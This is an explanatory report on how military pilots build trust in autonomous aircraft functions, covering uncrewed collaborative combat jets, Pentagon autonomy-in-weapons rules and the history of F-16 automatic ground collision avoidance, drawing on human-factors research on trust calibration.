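# How aircrew build trust in autonomous functions of military aircraft through training and status displays

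## Autonomous functions in military aircraft and what it means to trust them

Military aircraft perform a growing number of tasks without continuous human control. These autonomous functions range from holding an altitude to searching an area and proposing a target. Aircrew must judge, often within seconds, when to leave a task to the aircraft and when to take it back, and this judgment matters most before a weapon is launched. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have studied how people make such judgments in laboratories, paper mills and cockpits, usually as a question of trust.

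A fighter pilot might be on patrol with an uncrewed jet flying some miles ahead. The pilot orders the uncrewed jet to search a valley for mobile missile launchers and goes back to watching the sky. The uncrewed jet's software chooses its route, altitude and sensors. Minutes later, a symbol appears on the pilot's screen over one of many vehicles, with the label "probable launcher" and a prompt to approve or refuse an attack.

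Two kinds of information on that screen can help. A status display shows the jet's activity, mode and health, for instance that it is searching, its radar is working and it has twenty minutes of fuel before it must turn back. A logic display shows the reasons for the proposal and how sure the software is, for instance that the vehicle's length and heat pattern match a launcher. Researchers use "transparency" to mean the degree to which displays show a system's state, reasons and likely next actions. Neither display shows whether the attack would serve the commander's intent, meaning the purpose, limits and desired result that the commander has set. The commander might want the valley quiet until a convoy has passed, which would make even a correctly identified launcher the wrong target. If the pilot approves, the aircraft releases the missile, and often nobody can reverse the decision.

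Much of this scene has already taken place in flight. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that in October 2026 an F-22 fighter pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, and the jet's software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks.

### From autopilots to uncrewed wingmen

The older functions are narrow. An autopilot holds a heading and an altitude, and a helicopter's auto-hover keeps it over one spot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), now on the US F-16 fleet, takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

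At the most autonomous end of the range, software flies the whole aircraft. In July 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight under the VENOM program. An earlier one-off test aircraft, the X-62A, had already shown that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight. VENOM converts ordinary fleet aircraft instead. A test pilot still monitors the agent from the cockpit, according to the US military's media service (DVIDS, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026).

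Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that take mission-level orders from a pilot or ground operator and determine how to carry them out. The US Air Force wants them to fly beside its crewed fighters, carrying extra sensors and weapons and taking risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes, and both designs had flown by the end of October 2025, according to El Español's *El Vengeance, el dron que acompañará a los cazas F-35 y F-15* (2026).

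The Air Force ordered production of both aircraft in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, but did not disclose how many it had ordered. It dropped the "Y" from the prototype names to mark the move into production, so the General Atomics aircraft is now the FQ-42A Vengeance and the Anduril aircraft is the FQ-44A Fury. The Air Force's goals are more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and roughly 1,000 in the long run, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026) gives a figure of at least 500 by 2032, with entry into service around the end of the decade.

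F-22 pilots will be the first to direct CCAs from the air. An Air Force official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the service chose the F-22 first partly because the aircraft was available, and that other fighters such as the F-35 would follow. The planned F-47 is also due to direct CCAs. It is still unclear how many CCAs one pilot will handle, though Trevithick notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight.

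Both designs have now fired a live missile. Anduril's jet did so in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The Vengeance later fired one from its internal weapons bay, as Stassis (2026) reported on December 1 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Each missile flew toward a digital target that existed only as data. Both aircraft are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, where the Air Force will look at how they fit into its operations.

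The Air Force contracts for the autonomy software separately from the airframes. Six companies share a six-year contract pool for the software, three of them are competing directly, and the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. It can still license software from any of the six afterward, and a government-owned architecture lets it move software between aircraft. This matters for trust because a pilot could spend a year learning how one company's software behaves and then have to work with another's in an identical jet.

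### Trust and reliance

Most of this field uses the definition of trust from Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A pilot who could check every step the uncrewed jet takes would face no uncertainty and so would not need to trust it. A pilot in a simulator has very little to lose and so is hardly vulnerable, which is a problem because much of the field's data comes from simulators.

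Reliance is the behavior of leaving a task to the system or accepting its recommendation. Lee and See describe how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A pilot under high workload, or mental demand, may hand a task to a system they doubt because they have no attention left to do it by hand. Researchers measure workload from pilots' own ratings or infer it from performance and bodily signals. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A pilot who has lost it may not realize that they should switch on a system now, even one they trust entirely.

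It can be hard to tell whether a crew distrusted an autonomous function or failed to use it for another reason, as a 2015 helicopter crash in the Gulf of Mexico shows. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2021), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, slides from US Air Force and Army laboratories, describe an Army UH-60M that took off at night into fog, in worse conditions than the crew's briefing had suggested. The crew became disoriented soon after takeoff. They set up the auto-hover but engaged it far too late, and the crash killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen. Brill and colleagues attribute the deaths to distrust. They may be right, but distrust is an inference from the late engagement. A crew that never regained its bearings might also have been too confused or too busy to press the button, and the same slides attribute about a third of aviation mishaps to lost situation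 awareness and spatial disorientation.

### When trust fits the system, and when it doesn't

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds that reliability and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. Undertrust in a cockpit can look like prudence. Pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS during its long development, but by 2017 the system had four confirmed saves.

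Lee and See want trust to have resolution and specificity, besides being calibrated on average. Resolution means that a large change in what the system can do produces a comparably large change in trust, and specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. The pilot over the valley might be right to trust the uncrewed jet completely to miss the hillside, fairly well to tell a launcher from a fuel truck on a clear day, and hardly at all to tell them apart through smoke. A single trust score for the jet would hide these differences.

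The usual terms for how people behave toward automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot on a long transit and takes over again to join a tanker. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. For example, the same pilot might stop checking the altitude and miss a slow descent. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, such as a warning system that the crew has learned to silence. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human. An uncrewed jet that left its pilot with little to do but approve a stream of target boxes would be an example. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

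False alarms are the common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers tend to overlook how many of them even accurate software produces when targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valley holds 1,000 vehicles and five are launchers. The software finds all five and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, about 20 vehicles. It has labeled 98 percent of the vehicles correctly, but 20 of the 25 proposals the pilot sees are wrong. A pilot who gives up on the list after the first dozen has a good reason. The pilot's trust should match the one-in-five chance that a given proposal is right, not the 98 percent that a brochure might advertise.

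Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It takes two forms. A pilot may approve a target labeled "probable launcher" although the camera image plainly shows a fuel truck, or may overlook an air-defense vehicle in full view because the software put no box around it. The bias overlaps with misuse, but it can occur without high trust. A tired pilot who would rate the software as mediocre on a questionnaire may still accept its proposal because rejecting it means repeating the search by hand.

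### Three claims about building trust

Military and industry work on this problem relies on the claims that repeated practice, clear status and logic displays, and validation against the commander's intent each build well-founded trust. The trust must be well-founded because many things can make pilots like a system, and an attractive display on a poor system does harm when it wins their trust.

If practice works, it does so by giving pilots a sample of the system's performance. Each sortie adds to that sample, and with enough of them the pilot's expectation should settle near the true success rate. Aircrew can't fly very many, though. A system that fails one time in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of completing thirty runs without a failure, and rarer failures will usually stay hidden for much longer. Pilots also sample only the tasks they delegate, so someone who always searches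 by hand learns nothing about how well the aircraft searches.

A system's past record, however long, helps only if the current case resembles the earlier ones, and the record can't show whether it does. In theory, displays can provide that information. If the status display shows a degraded radar, or the logic display shows that the software matched a vehicle by outline alone because its engine was cold, the pilot has a reason not to rely on the good record in that case. This is another example of specificity, because the information lets the pilot's trust change with the system's capability from minute to minute.

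A system can have an excellent record and reasons the pilot can follow, and still serve the wrong aim. Validation against intent addresses this by checking, before release, that the proposed target, timing and weapon fit the purpose and limits the commander set. In the valley, this check catches the proposed strike on the launcher that the commander wanted to leave alone until the convoy was through. More practice would not have revealed the problem, because the software did what it had always done well.

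The claims correspond fairly well to the three bases of trust in Lee and See: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose fits least well. A commander's intent, unlike the designers' purpose, changes with each mission, so an aircraft can violate that intent while doing exactly what its designers planned. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one, and that trust is sturdier when it rests on an understanding of motives than on a record of reliability. The last finding comes from research on close personal relationships, so it is only a reasonable hypothesis about fighter pilots and software.

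### Why weapon release is the hard case

Most mistakes in relying on automation are easy to correct. If the autopilot turns the wrong way, the pilot sees it, takes over and trusts the autopilot a little less next time. Lee and See model trust as this kind of loop, in which people adjust their trust based on what they learn from relying on the automation. At weapon release, the pilot learns of a mistake only after the harm is done, and sometimes never does, because the pilot has left the area and may not find out what the targeted vehicle was.

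The stakes also change how sure a pilot needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is right, *B* the benefit of hitting a real launcher and *H* the harm of hitting anything else. Approval does more good than harm on average only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the pilot needs *p* above 0.9. For a reversible step such as sending the jet for a closer look, the harm of being wrong is tiny, so weak evidence is enough. No rules of engagement reduce to this calculation, but it explains why a pilot with perfectly calibrated trust could follow the software's suggestions about where to look and still refuse to fire on its recommendation alone.

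Operators also have little time to decide. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned at a simulation and training conference on December 1 that connecting all the sensors risks overwhelming operators with data. Trevithick quotes Cropsey's standard for the person making lethal decisions: the choice should be "largely intuitive" in the heat of battle. That is a sensible response to workload, but it is in tension with the points above, because approving a system's recommendation out of automation bias also feels intuitive.

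Proposals from the same hypothetical software can be right far more often in training than in combat. On a practice range with 50 vehicles, 25 of them launchers, it finds all 25 and wrongly flags half a vehicle on average. Pilots would correctly learn that its proposals are right about 98 times in 100 on that range, but over the valley, with no change to the software, four proposals in five are wrong. A real opponent would raise the error rate further with decoys, camouflage and jamming, which a digital target does not produce by itself.

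In its statement on the July firing, the U.S. Air Force reserves the decision to release any weapon exclusively for a human operator. In the same statement, Gen. Dale White, who manages the service's major weapon programs, welcomes evidence that CCAs can carry out the weapon employment sequence autonomously within parameters the pilot defines. These positions are compatible, but if the pilot sets wide parameters ten minutes before launch, most of the trusting happens then, before any particular vehicle has appeared on the screen.

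## Deciding what the aircraft may do without the pilot

Engineers and officials decide which tasks the software may do at all, and who can stop it, long before a pilot sets limits for one flight. Their choices determine what the crew has to trust. A pilot who steers an uncrewed jet by remote control has to trust its engine and radio link, while one who sends it to search a valley also has to trust its software to tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

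### Stages of a task, and what silence means

The standard way of dividing the work comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who in 2000 described four stages that can be automated: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The uncrewed jet over the valley gathers information when it sweeps its radar and camera along the road. It analyzes that information when it matches a vehicle's length and heat pattern to a launcher, chooses when it ranks the vehicles and proposes attacking one, and acts when it fires. Designers can set the degree of automation separately for each stage. This jet gathers and analyzes information almost entirely by itself and does most of the choosing, but it can't fire until the pilot approves.

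Human approval at the end can mean less than it seems to, because the pilot chooses only among vehicles that the software has already boxed. If the jet skipped a side road or classified a launcher as a bus, the pilot gets no prompt.

When software chooses or carries out an action, a lot depends on what happens if the pilot does not respond. If a person must approve, the software does not act without a reply. If a person can veto, the software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. If a person is only informed, the software acts and then reports, and an objection can at best affect what it does next. Military writers usually call approval having a "human in the loop" and veto having a "human on the loop."

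In the invented search described earlier, the software proposes 25 vehicles, of which only five are launchers. If the pilot is too busy to answer one prompt in five but judges the rest perfectly, five proposals go unanswered. Under approval, those five lapse, and on average one real launcher is not attacked. Under veto, all five attacks go ahead, and on average four of them hit vehicles that are not launchers.

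Requiring approval isn't always the safer default, though. An aircraft about to hit a hillside needs to act unless the pilot stops it, because a pilot who has blacked out can't approve anything. A remote operator can't approve anything either if the radio link fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives this as a reason for wanting lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without manual human control and could keep operating where an enemy has degraded or cut communications.

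A veto works only if the pilot is following events closely enough to object, and automation makes that harder. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the U.S. Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists lower situation awareness among the known drawbacks of automation, and says that decision aids tend to lengthen decisions, often without making them more accurate. So a prompt that requires approval takes up some of the time it is supposed to save.

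### One patrol, task by task

The table divides a patrol between a pilot in a crewed fighter and one uncrewed jet that the pilot directs. It is based on the Air Force's stated position that a human decides on every weapon release. The times are only rough illustrations, since actual times vary with speed, height and distance.

| Task | Who acts | Who can stop it | Time to judge | What the crew must know |
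|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the route | The jet's software | The pilot, with a new order | Minutes | Where the jet is going, its fuel, and what it will do if the link drops |
| Avoiding terrain | The jet's software | Nobody in time; the pilot learns of it afterward | A second or two | Beforehand, how low it may fly and whether its terrain data are sound; afterward, that it has left its route |
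| Keeping formation | The jet's software | The pilot, by ordering it farther away | Seconds when close, half a minute or more at several miles | The spacing it is holding, whether it is still tracking the fighter, and which way it will turn to avoid a collision |
| Searching | The jet's software | The pilot, by redirecting or recalling it | Minutes | Which ground it has covered, which sensors are working, and what it recognizes poorly |
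| Proposing a target | The jet's software | The pilot, by refusing or ordering a closer look | Seconds to minutes, less if the target is about to move | The evidence for the label, how often such proposals are right in these conditions, and what else is nearby |
| Releasing a weapon | The jet, once the pilot approves | The pilot before launch; often nobody after it | Whatever remains of the time for judging the proposal | Everything needed to judge the proposal, and whether the attack fits the commander's purpose and limits |

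The tasks that allow the least time also have the simplest test of success. No commander on any mission wants the jet to hit a hill or the pilot's own aircraft, so designers can decide these cases in advance, and the pilot loses little by having no say. But whether to destroy a particular launcher depends on facts that no sensor on the jet detects, such as a convoy due in an hour. The 2015 U.S. Air Force report makes a similar distinction and would let software take over from an airman automatically only in limited cases, such as when time is very short or people are about to die. Otherwise, airmen would decide when to use it based on how much they trust it, whether they can verify what it does, the risk, and how badly the mission needs it.

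The pilot can't easily tell when the software has missed a vehicle, because a bad search gives no sign that anything has gone wrong. Searching is therefore less safe to delegate than it looks, even though the pilot can recall the jet at any moment.

Handing over the flying may leave a pilot with more attention for the weapons. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had participants fly a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, with ground targets to strike, a refueling to complete and missile sites to avoid. Participants missed a third of their strikes with no help, about one in eight with an autopilot they could switch on, and one in twelve when software recommended taking over altitude and heading and they could accept or refuse. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because participants always flew unaided first, then with the autopilot, then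 with the recommendations, and repeated that sequence on much the same mission.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rules for weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to approval. Its software may still find, track, identify and prioritize targets, time the shot and guide the missile. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets with no further human action. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised," meaning the operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which corresponds to veto.

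Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but choosing a general type of target does not count as selection. The same jet, with the same missile and software, is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when the pilot orders it to attack one identified launcher and an autonomous weapon when the pilot orders it to attack any launcher it finds in the valley.

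Semi-autonomous weapons need no special permission under the directive. Most autonomous ones need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive uses are exempt, such as a supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed aircraft and engages equipment, not people. A jet might therefore shoot down an incoming missile on its own unless the pilot stopped it.

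The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy therefore does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The Air Force has promised that a human will decide every weapon release, which is more than the directive requires.

The directive's other clauses correspond to the claims that practice, displays and validation against intent build well-founded trust. The training clauses support the claim about practice by requiring the services to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The services must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The clause on realistic testing requires the weapon to perform as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It also supports the claim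 about practice, because a test program can supply a much longer record than any pilot could build up alone. The directive does not specify a number of practice runs or a pass mark.

Three clauses bear on the claim about displays. They require interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, to give transparent feedback on system status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The deactivation procedures help more to limit the damage from misplaced trust than to build trust.

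None of these clauses requires a logic display. The closest provision calls for technologies and data sources to be transparent to, and auditable and explainable by, "relevant personnel," who might be engineers or accident investigators rather than aircrew. A jet that displayed its status very well but labeled an object "probable launcher" without explaining why could plausibly comply.

A separate clause covers validation against intent. Weapons must complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from the operator. The requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" also belongs under validation against intent, since judging whether to use force means judging its purpose. In the valley, if the commander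 had ruled out strikes before a set hour, the jet would have to hold fire or request operator input. If that rule were given only in the mission briefing, the jet would have no limit to follow. Turning intent into limits that software can follow is a separate problem.

### Rules in motion

The 2023 text may no longer be current. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

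The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "controllable," meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A system that acts unless a person vetoes it would meet that definition as easily as one that waits for approval. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the speed of the revision, and in a June letter (Gallego, 2026) he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. Targeting recommendations matter for CCAs because the 2023 text does not require senior review of systems that only recommend targets.

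The Pentagon also revised its targeting guidance in April without publishing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new guidance describes a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the guidance concerns the future and the official described current practice, but crews that now train to approve actions may later have to learn to veto them. Congress could also intervene, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

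French policy is worded more firmly than American policy, but the two differ less over what happens when time is very short. In 2021 the French defense ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined narrowly as weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by human command. It accepted partly autonomous weapons under conditions. Paul and colleagues, who include researchers at the French air force academy's research center, call a human in the loop a fundamental requirement of the Future Combat Air System, a European program to pair a new fighter with drones. That is their description, not official doctrine, and their own design would let software bypass the human's choice when time is very short.

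### Is "appropriate" precise enough?

The directive does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require manual control or a human in the loop. Someone might therefore assess the area, send the weapon and leave it to operate by itself.

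The argument for flexible wording is that no single level would suit every target. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, opposes removing humans from lethal decisions in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. But in *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude and open ocean. A pilot could encounter both conditions on one patrol, with an enemy aircraft alone in the sky and a truck parked in a village below. If a rule strict enough for the truck also applied to the enemy aircraft, that aircraft could kill the pilot.

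Defenders can also point to the review process as a kind of test. Before a system is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Lawfare, a national security law site, praised the 2023 revision for clarifying which systems need closer scrutiny.

However, the directive does not specify what the demonstration must show. Legal phrases such as "reasonable care" are also vague, but published court cases show how to apply them. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through the process, so instructors outside it have no precedents to follow.

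Critics disagree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Just Security argues that its definitions should be tightened rather than overhauled, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised." *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would redefine the weapon to include the whole chain that leads to a strike. In the valley, that could bring the search software under the same scrutiny as the missile, which makes sense if a pilot can only approve what the search finds.

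The directive leaves the principle unfinished. It assigns officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles on AI, one of which repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, suggests that this work often stalls. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed, each working on a different military AI project, said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a separate memo. But the division that teaches program staff about these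 guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

A human decision doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In 2009, after radio intercepts, sniper reports and a machine-gun team all agreed, Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. That engagement would have met a standard that required only a human decision.

A squadron could set a gradable standard that requires a pilot with the real display, a normal workload and ten seconds to decide to refuse at least nine in ten planted false proposals and name the commander's limit that applies to each. These figures are invented. Someone with authority would have to choose the real ones, because the pass mark also sets how many wrong attacks the service is prepared to accept.

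## How F-16 pilots came to accept automatic ground collision avoidance

Since 2014, F-16 pilots have let the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) steer them away from terrain, a task that leaves them no time to approve or veto anything. Researchers surveyed and interviewed pilots as they began using it, and Auto GCAS is now the best-documented case of military pilots learning to trust a system that takes the controls from them.

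The system exists because pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, overloaded, or unconscious after a hard turn drains blood from the head. Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system.

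### From prediction to recovery

Auto GCAS uses a digital map of terrain heights. According to Niedober, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, the software uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on the map, then compares the aircraft's projected path with a profile of the nearby terrain built from the map. The projection includes a model of the recovery maneuver, so the comparison shows whether a hard pull-up begun now would clear the ground. As long as it would, the software does not intervene.

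When the aircraft's projected path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over. According to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, it rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 G, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times normal weight. It keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

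The collision avoidance software does not check whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or simply leaving little margin. This makes the system fairly easy to explain to a squadron, but it also means that an error in the map or position data could cause an unnecessary pull-up.

Pilots can switch the system off, which helps explain an odd feature of its design. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three design rules in order of priority:

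1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission. In practice this means avoiding nuisance activations, which are interventions that the pilot considers unnecessary or too early.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities. A hypothetical example shows why that can be sensible. If a cautious design could prevent every ground collision but pulled up so early that pilots left it on for only half their flights, it would prevent about half the crashes. A design that missed 2 percent of collisions but stayed on for 90 percent of flights would prevent about 88 percent.

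### The nuisance budget

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off. Engineers had usually tried to use height above the ground to define when a system was acting too early. In 1997 the Auto GCAS team, working with Sweden, used time in seconds instead.

Pilots flew at terrain in a range of conditions, pulled up when they reached their comfort limit, and then rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings let engineers tell whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Pilots accepted an avoidance maneuver if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's available performance, and if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a maneuver would just miss the ground. This interval is called the nuisance budget. The same interval should apply to other aircraft because the calculation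 already accounts for aircraft performance.

The map, the navigation system and the model of the recovery all contain small errors, so the collision avoidance system has to pull up a little sooner to allow for each one. The engineers had to keep the combined margin short, because if it had added up to two seconds, the system would have been safe but pilots would have hated it.

The timeline below is illustrative, but its speed comes from a real incident. An F-16 was flying at 652 knots (about 1,100 feet per second) when Auto GCAS stepped in after its student pilot had blacked out, according to published figures quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site. The timeline assumes flat ground, a 50-degree dive, constant speed, one second to roll upright and then a steady 5-G pull. The height lost in the pull is (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)], where *V* is speed, *g* is gravity,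 *n* is the number of Gs and *γ* is the dive angle. That gives about 3,200 feet, on top of the 840 or so lost during the roll.

| Seconds from the last possible recovery | Height above ground | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5,700 ft | Latest useful warning, since an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond |
| −1.5 | 5,300 ft | Earliest pull-up that pilots accept |
| 0 | 4,100 ft | Last moment at which a recovery clears the ground |
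| +1 | 3,200 ft | Wings level, and the 5-G pull begins |
| +8 | Just above 0 | The aircraft levels off |

The last two rows are for a recovery that starts at the last possible moment. If it starts 1.5 seconds earlier, the aircraft levels off with about 1,300 feet to spare.

The same calculation for a shallow gun attack shows why recovery could not be triggered at a fixed height. In a 10-degree dive at 450 knots, the last possible recovery begins at about 200 feet and the earliest acceptable one at about 400. A system that always pulled up at 5,000 feet would ruin every such attack, and one that always waited until 400 feet would pull up far too late to save the student.

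Warnings fail for a related reason. Even a fully aware pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so any warning early enough to work comes at least half a second earlier than pilots will accept. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no ground warning can be free of nuisance alerts, and that the recovery has to be automated to remove the pilot's reaction time. An automatic system can interfere less than a warning because it can wait longer before acting, although the usual complaint about systems that take the controls is that they interfere more.

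### Three decades of resistance

Work on Auto GCAS began in 1984 aboard a research F-16, but the system did not reach squadrons until September 2014. The delay was partly technical, because the first version relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground below and so gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Pilot resistance and a lack of money also slowed the work. When Air Force funding ran out in 1996, the team looked for foreign partners, and Sweden joined.

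Some decision makers did not think good pilots needed the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports a saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak." Interviewees also said that combat systems often win funding ahead of safety systems, so supporters promoted Auto GCAS as both. The turning point was the defense secretary's 2003 order to halve accidents. A Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite a series of new warning systems, and that fighters could meet the goal only with Auto GCAS.

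The final test program ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons. That record puts the failure rate below about 2 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, in conditions like those in the tests. This rate covers only situations in which the system acted. The more familiar figure of 98 percent is the share of past ground collisions that the system would have prevented.

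### What the test pilots and engineers reported

Before the system was fielded, Koltai, Lyons and their colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman. All had flown with it, and they had worked on it for a median of two and a half years. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews of between 20 minutes and an hour.

The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They told the interviewers that it did not pull up sooner than they would have, which one might expect after the 1997 tests. They also valued the reliability they had seen in testing. It helped that the maneuver was familiar, because pilots already learn to recover by rolling wings level and pulling 5 G.

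Pilots could also see an automatic recovery coming. When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, a glass plate in front of the pilot that overlays symbols on the outside view. The chevrons move toward each other as time runs out and meet when the pull-up begins. An alert pilot can make the recovery first, so the chevrons restore some of the choice that automation removed.

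Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both as they remembered their early impressions and at the time of the study. Most had at first trusted it less than their own estimate of its capability warranted. By the time of the study, their trust nearly matched that estimate but was still slightly low. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as trust becoming calibrated. The result is encouraging, but both ratings were the pilots' own opinions, so a pilot who badly misjudged the system's capability could still have marked a perfect match.

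The 15 engineers in a companion study also ended up slightly skeptical. The 12 who were interviewed said their final trust rested on test data and that their early impressions had little effect on it. When asked how much automation they would accept in Auto GCAS on a ten-step scale, 80 percent of the engineers chose step seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then always tells the person what it did. Most of the test pilots chose the same step, even though their profession trains people to rely on themselves.

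Trust in the engineers also mattered. Some pilots said they trusted the system more before ever flying it because they thought its developers were competent, and they would rather hear about new technology from a fellow pilot than from a manager or an engineer. Bad information also spread between pilots, and the interviewers heard gossip that Auto GCAS didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

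Everyone who answered had helped develop or test the collision avoidance system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the answers too favorable. Some of the pilots also said their colleagues would benefit from it but they would not need it themselves. A squadron of pilots who think that way could easily leave it switched off.

### Pilots in ordinary squadrons

The harder test was with pilots who had not helped build the system. In 2015 the laboratory's researchers began visiting F-16 bases. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists Utah, Alaska, Italy and South Korea on their itinerary. They sampled about 500 F-16 pilots over three years. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides, summarizes the findings.

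| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

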